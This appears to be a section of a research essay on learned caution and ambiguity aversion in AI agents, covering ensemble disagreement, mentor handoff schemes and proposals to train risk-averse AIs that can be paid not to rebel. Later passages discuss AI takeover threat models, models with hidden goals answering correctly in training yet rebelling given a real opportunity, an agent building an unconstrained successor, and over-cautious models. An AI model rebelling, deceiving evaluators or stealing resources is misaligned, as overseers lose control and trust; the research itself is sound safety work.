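Ellsberg's colour swap would be another good test, but Grau-Moya and colleagues do not report trying it on their agents. Suppose the agents have trained with both payoff rules, and now choose between an urn with five green and five red marbles and an urn whose mix of green and red is hidden. The result would probably depend on whether the ensemble had trained on hidden marbles:

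- If it had not, its members would probably disagree about the hidden urn whichever colour wins. A meta-policy trained on bad blue marbles would then choose the known urn both times, as many people do in Ellsberg's thought experiment.
- If it had, and both colours were equally common in training, all the members would learn that the hidden urn is worth 0 on average. They would agree, so the meta-policy would have no reason to avoid it.

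Young generalizes the second case by proving that well-trained meta-learners come to agree even when real uncertainty remains. In one experiment, a hidden variable set the probability of an outcome at either 10% or 90%, and the data contained no information about which, so the best forecast was 50%. As ensembles of eight networks learned this, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, although the true uncertainty about the hidden variable stayed at 0.3681 on the same scale. Algorithm 2 therefore detects novelty, which is narrower than ambiguity. An agent can know nothing about the odds in a familiar kind of situation without any disagreement in the ensemble.

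Economists have offered a similar explanation of ambiguity aversion in people. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that people who avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn are misapplying a rule that serves them well elsewhere. When people bet on a horse or buy a used car, the other party often knows more or can influence the odds, so it makes sense to be wary. In a laboratory where nobody can rig the urn, the same wariness is a mistake. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of the subjects who correctly combined the probabilities of two-stage lotteries were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to it. This correlation is consistent with ambiguity aversion being a mistake, but it cannot show where the aversion came from. The meta-policy trained on bad blue marbles fits their account well, because it learned that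 unfamiliar things bring low rewards and applies this even where it may be false.

Grau-Moya and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They see it as an advantage that their agents' attitudes come from experience, and ask whether a cycling accident would make someone more risk-averse when driving. But they also link ambiguity to open worlds, where the agent's list of hypotheses may be incomplete, as opposed to closed worlds, where the list covers everything relevant. In an open world, a lack of evidence for a statement does not make it false. Adding priors leads to a regress, because the agent can be unsure about those too. The agent can instead use a default policy or assume the worst.

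I'd expect this argument to apply to the ensemble more than to the meta-policy.

The ensemble has no hypothesis about yellow marbles, and the disagreement among its members reveals this. The meta-policy then applies an expectation it learned from blue marbles, which is ordinary closed-world reasoning. A learned expectation therefore best explains the reported results, though it is unusual in that it concerns novelty in general rather than any particular colour. The agent's caution is more sensible the better the novelties in its training represent those it meets later.

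### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

In the urn experiments, the meta-policy's input consists almost entirely of the mean and spread of the ensemble's Q-values. If the members agree on a wrong value, this input resembles that of a familiar situation, and the meta-policy acts on the error. For example, if green marbles began to give a reward of −1, all 20 agents would still assign a high value to a visibly green urn, and they would not disagree enough to reveal the change. Further training on blue marbles would not fix this, because the meta-policy's input would still contain no sign of the error. An ambiguity-averse meta-policy could even do worse than a neutral one, by rejecting a good option that the members disagree about and choosing a bad one that they all overrate.

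*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found shared errors of this kind in ensembles of five reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. As training moved the answers away from the data the reward models had learned from, all the members came to favour some of the same flaws. In one task, about 8% of the answers in the original data were lists, compared with roughly 50% after training with the ensemble. Ensembles generally did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately, but even then they did not prevent the problem.

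The yellow marbles avoid this problem because they activate a previously unused input, whose weights differ at random between networks. A list consists of familiar words and symbols, so networks with similar training can easily make the same mistake about it. Most novelty outside the laboratory is probably more like the list than the marbles.

More recent evidence on disagreement is mixed. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) studied networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. In a family of five such models, the rank correlation between disagreement and error size was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.027 when they were random. In two other families, tested with varied starting situations and actions, the correlations were 0.776 and 0.417. Disagreement can therefore be informative away from the training data,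 but a designer would have to check this for each system.

Another option is to train the ensemble to disagree, instead of relying on its random initial weights. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) trains an ensemble of Q-networks this way and treats high variance as a sign that the environment is unfamiliar. This should make accidental agreement less likely, but the ensemble still has to learn from samples that someone chose to represent unfamiliar environments, much as the blue marbles stand in for the yellow ones.

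## What the methods offer for cautious behaviour

Grau-Moya and colleagues propose that agents learn from experience how cautious to be in different contexts. A cautious agent could lower its estimate of an uncertain option's value, or take a default action such as stopping.

The experiments mostly support the first form, since both training methods change how the agent values its options. The closest they come to a default action is the certain urn. A default action also has to be safe in the situation where the agent takes it. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot but not for a car in fast traffic, and a meta-policy that receives only Q-values can't distinguish the two situations.

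### Caution without practice on novelty

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) had pursued the same goal without giving the agent an equivalent of the blue marbles. Its method trains an ensemble of networks to predict rewards in familiar situations, and treats each network as one guess about the rewards in an unfamiliar one. The algorithm repeatedly draws N of these guesses, finds the k guesses under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy on those. When k equals N, this is ordinary averaging, and when k is 1 and N is large, it approaches the worst-case rule of the ambiguity-averse agent.

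In the first task, the agent sees an image and has eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn a reward of +1 if correct. The eleventh, which amounts to asking for help, always earns +0.25. The researchers trained the networks on handwritten digits and then showed them clothing and letters. A policy that followed a single network's predictions asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing images. A second policy, optimised separately for each image against the worst-case prediction from 20 networks, asked for help on 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters, but on only 2% of new digits.

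This works because the help action gives the same reward whatever the image, so all the networks learn its value and disagree only about the values of the other ten actions. The letters on which the agent failed to ask for help tended to resemble digits, such as "o" and "s". In these cases, the networks in the ensemble seem to have agreed on a wrong answer.

Algorithm 1 would not have helped in this task. Each action has a fixed reward for a given image, so all ten candidate outcomes would give the same reward and the tilt would have no effect.

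A second task has no obvious safe option. Naming digit a gives a reward of a + 1 if correct and −(a + 2)/9 if wrong. Every blind guess has an expected reward of −0.1, but naming 9 gives either +10 or −1.22, while naming 0 gives either +1 or −0.22, so 0 is the cautious choice. The researchers report that their method also produced cautious behaviour in this task and in a driving task on a grid.

To reach the 89%, the method has to solve a new optimisation problem for every unfamiliar image, whereas a trained meta-policy can respond at once. The most cautious version of a single policy optimised for all the clothing images together asked for help only 29% of the time, because the worst case averaged over many images is milder than the worst case for each. The advantage of the method is that the agent's pessimism does not depend on which novelties a designer chose for training.

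### Does caution require leaving Bayes-optimality?

Pessimism lowers an agent's return when the unfamiliar option is the better one. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out during training. Most methods for this problem penalise actions that the data do not cover, but the paper's algorithm, Neubay, does not. It trains 100 models of the environment on the dataset, then trains an agent with memory to maximise its average return across those models. In effect, this is memory-based meta-learning in which the "tasks" are different guesses about one environment. The agent is neutral towards ambiguity because it averages over the guesses instead of planning for the worst one.

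A two-armed bandit played for 100 rounds illustrates the advantage. The dataset contains only pulls of the first arm, which pays half the time. The models' predictions are similar for this arm, but their disagreement is about ten times as large for the second. A conservative agent subtracts λ × disagreement from each arm's estimated reward. If λ is large enough, it chooses the first arm in every round, however good the second one is. The neutral agent tries the second arm and then commits to whichever seems better.

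Suppose the agent needs ten pulls to find out how often the second arm pays. If the arm pays 90% of the time, the agent earns about 90 points instead of 50, a gain of 40. If it pays 10% of the time, the agent earns about 46, a loss of 4.

On 33 datasets of simulated robot control, the results were less one-sided:

| Benchmark (average score) | Neubay | Leading conservative method reported |
|---|---|---|
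| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit hand control, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Neubay had the best mean score on seven datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality data, as expected from the bandit, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality data from a narrow range of behaviour. Adding a penalty to Neubay did not help on average. A mild penalty left the D4RL locomotion score almost unchanged, and the strongest reduced it to 57.4.

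Neubay still uses disagreement between its models, but to decide how far to trust them. It cuts off an imagined sequence of events once the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. So an agent can take its own ignorance into account without being averse to it. But these benchmarks score average return in a simulator, where a fall loses the agent a few points. The argument from the bandit fails if one pull of the second arm can do irreversible harm.

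Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address that case with a Bayesian agent. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it assigns probability q to receiving −L for ever after, the value it expects is at most

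(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) · q.

The predicted value reaches −1 when q = 2/(L + 1), or 0.2% for L = 999. Whenever it is −1 or lower, the agent hands control to a mentor, a trusted human or AI policy, for that step. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried.

One of Ebtekar and Cohen's two main results is a capability theorem, which assumes that the true environment has some weight in the agent's prior and never gives a negative reward. The theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors, excluding any that the agent samples too rarely. Over T steps, the expected sum of the agent's squared shortfalls grows no faster than about T^(2/3) · log T, so the average shortfall goes to zero. The share of steps on which mentors act also goes to zero.

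The safety theorem assumes a prior that covers every environment a computer program can simulate and favours short programs. Its measure of a moment's novelty is M, the probability that a random program reading the history so far halts at exactly that point. M is high when a short rule, such as "stop the first time the reactor door opens", picks out the moment. For some constant C, whenever M is at least C/(L + 1), the predicted value is −1 or lower and a mentor acts. When the agent acts for itself, M stays below that threshold after its action.

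A corollary applies this to events. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. If L is at least 2^(K + c), for another constant c, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has, so it never causes the event at all if the mentors never would.

The guarantee requires L to double for each extra bit needed to describe a catastrophe. The capability bound includes a term of 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3), and a squared shortfall cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until T passes 216(L + 1)^6. For L = 999, that is more than 10^20 steps. An agent might learn much faster, but the theorems do not guarantee it. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, and they acknowledge that their agent is uncomputable, that it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and that it might build a successor without its constraints.

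An agent that maximises expected reward can therefore be very cautious without a worst-case rule if, under its prior, anything new might be disastrous. The meta-policy has to learn a similar expectation from blue marbles, while Ebtekar and Cohen build it in. But their complete agent is not Bayes-optimal, because the optimising part plans as if it would never have to yield to a mentor. The mentor acts as a default action, and the design's safety depends on it.

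### The case for risk-averse AIs

Many AI safety researchers worry that an AI might gamble on rebelling against its developers. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power. If an AI turned out to have the wrong goals, its developers could then pay it to cooperate. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe in return for not trying, while a risk-averse one might accept very little.

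They recommend the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets its aversion to risk. In their main example α is 0.01. The AI can rebel, with a 50% chance of gaining almost unlimited wealth, or cooperate, with a 51% chance that humans will actually pay it x dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.50. Cooperating is worth 0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which passes 0.50 at x = 100 · ln 51, or about $393. They give the necessary offer as about $394, which comes to roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

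The certainty equivalent for this utility function is

CE = −(1/α) · log E[exp(−αw)],

which is the free energy with β = −α. Take an even chance of $100 or nothing. At α = 0.01, the expectation is 0.5 · exp(−1) + 0.5 ≈ 0.684, and −100 · log 0.684 ≈ 38. The AI therefore values the gamble at about $38, not $50, and prefers a sure $40.

An agent trained with Algorithm 1 at β = −0.01 learns the tilted mean instead, so it would value the same gamble at about $27. For an even chance of $1,000, the free energy is $69 but the exact tilted mean is only about 5 cents. Such an agent would refuse to rebel, but it would also turn down most of the useful risks that Thornley and MacAskill want an AI to accept, so their proposal needs the free energy itself.

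A serious objection is that the scheme fails against the most powerful AIs. However large the offer, cooperation is worth no more than the probability that humans pay, so an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid will rebel. Thornley and MacAskill accept this but reply that weaker AIs will come first and will be less confident, partly because any apparent chance to take over might be a test. Developers could pay those AIs to reveal their real goals and to help align their successors. The reply is reasonable, but it means that risk aversion only gives people more time, and its value depends on how well they use that time.

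### Risk attitudes in language models

Current language models are mostly moving away from risk aversion. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, against various sure amounts. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as perfectly risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 more so still, with very high rates of refusal. Opus 5 was also less consistent. Showing it the choices together or separately moved its certainty equivalent by 1.459 tokens, and did not affect the other three frontier models at all. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable, but its own table shows the opposite.)

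*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports near-complete ambiguity aversion in models that reason before answering. Its detailed results are for Qwen3-4B, a small open model that follows expected value closely when the odds are known.

Several groups have trained language models to be more risk-averse without using the 2022 methods. Neubay and Golden Handcuffs do not use them either. When a question states the odds and the prizes, researchers can calculate the desired answer with a program and train the model on it directly, without distorting outcomes or building a meta-policy.

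Developers can train only on small gambles, so it matters whether the learned attitude extends to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices and tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe "cooperate" option 2% of the time. The rate rose to about 70% when the model learned from worked answers, whether or not some of the questions had tied options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave 52%, and adding a risk-averse direction to the model's internal activity gave 39%. The attitude clearly carries over, but a model that fails to cooperate in three cases out of ten is not a reliable failsafe, as the researchers say. The questions were also hypothetical, and a model with hidden goals could give the desired answers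 in training but still take a real opportunity to rebel.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried teaching risk aversion as a character trait. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse agent, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave them to a copy of the model as instructions. They then trained the original model, which was not given the instructions, to respond as the copy would. The training prompts were open-ended situations and did not use the test's format, a menu of options with numerical probabilities.

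All four models could follow the description when it was in the prompt, but they differed in how well they learned to follow it once it was removed. On the standard test, the two Gemma models did nearly as well as copies given the description, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The pattern changed when the format did, for example when the decision was part of a longer piece of work or when words such as "likely" replaced the numbers. The best character-trained Qwen models then chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, against 46–57% for versions trained directly on the standard format. For Gemma, direct training did as well or better, so a result from one model family is weak evidence about another.

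The larger Gemma model also became too cautious. On gambles close to the point of indifference, it answered without calculating and was over-cautious every time. Too much caution can be dangerous as well as wasteful. Thornley and MacAskill point out that an excessively risk-averse AI would rather steal a small sum with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come. At α = 0.1, a 99% chance of stealing $10 is worth 0.63 in utility, while a 51% chance of being paid $394 is worth only 0.51.

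An adjustable level of caution might make such errors easier to correct. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* found that feeding the desired risk level into the model's parameters controlled its behaviour more reliably than stating the level in the prompt.

In the experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, general knowledge scores barely changed and power-seeking changed only modestly, but all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards over later ones. That could interfere with the plan to pay AIs for cooperation. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment for alignment research until people can judge its quality, and estimate that an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year would need about $633 if it had to wait five years. An AI with a higher discount rate would need more, or might not accept a delayed payment at all.
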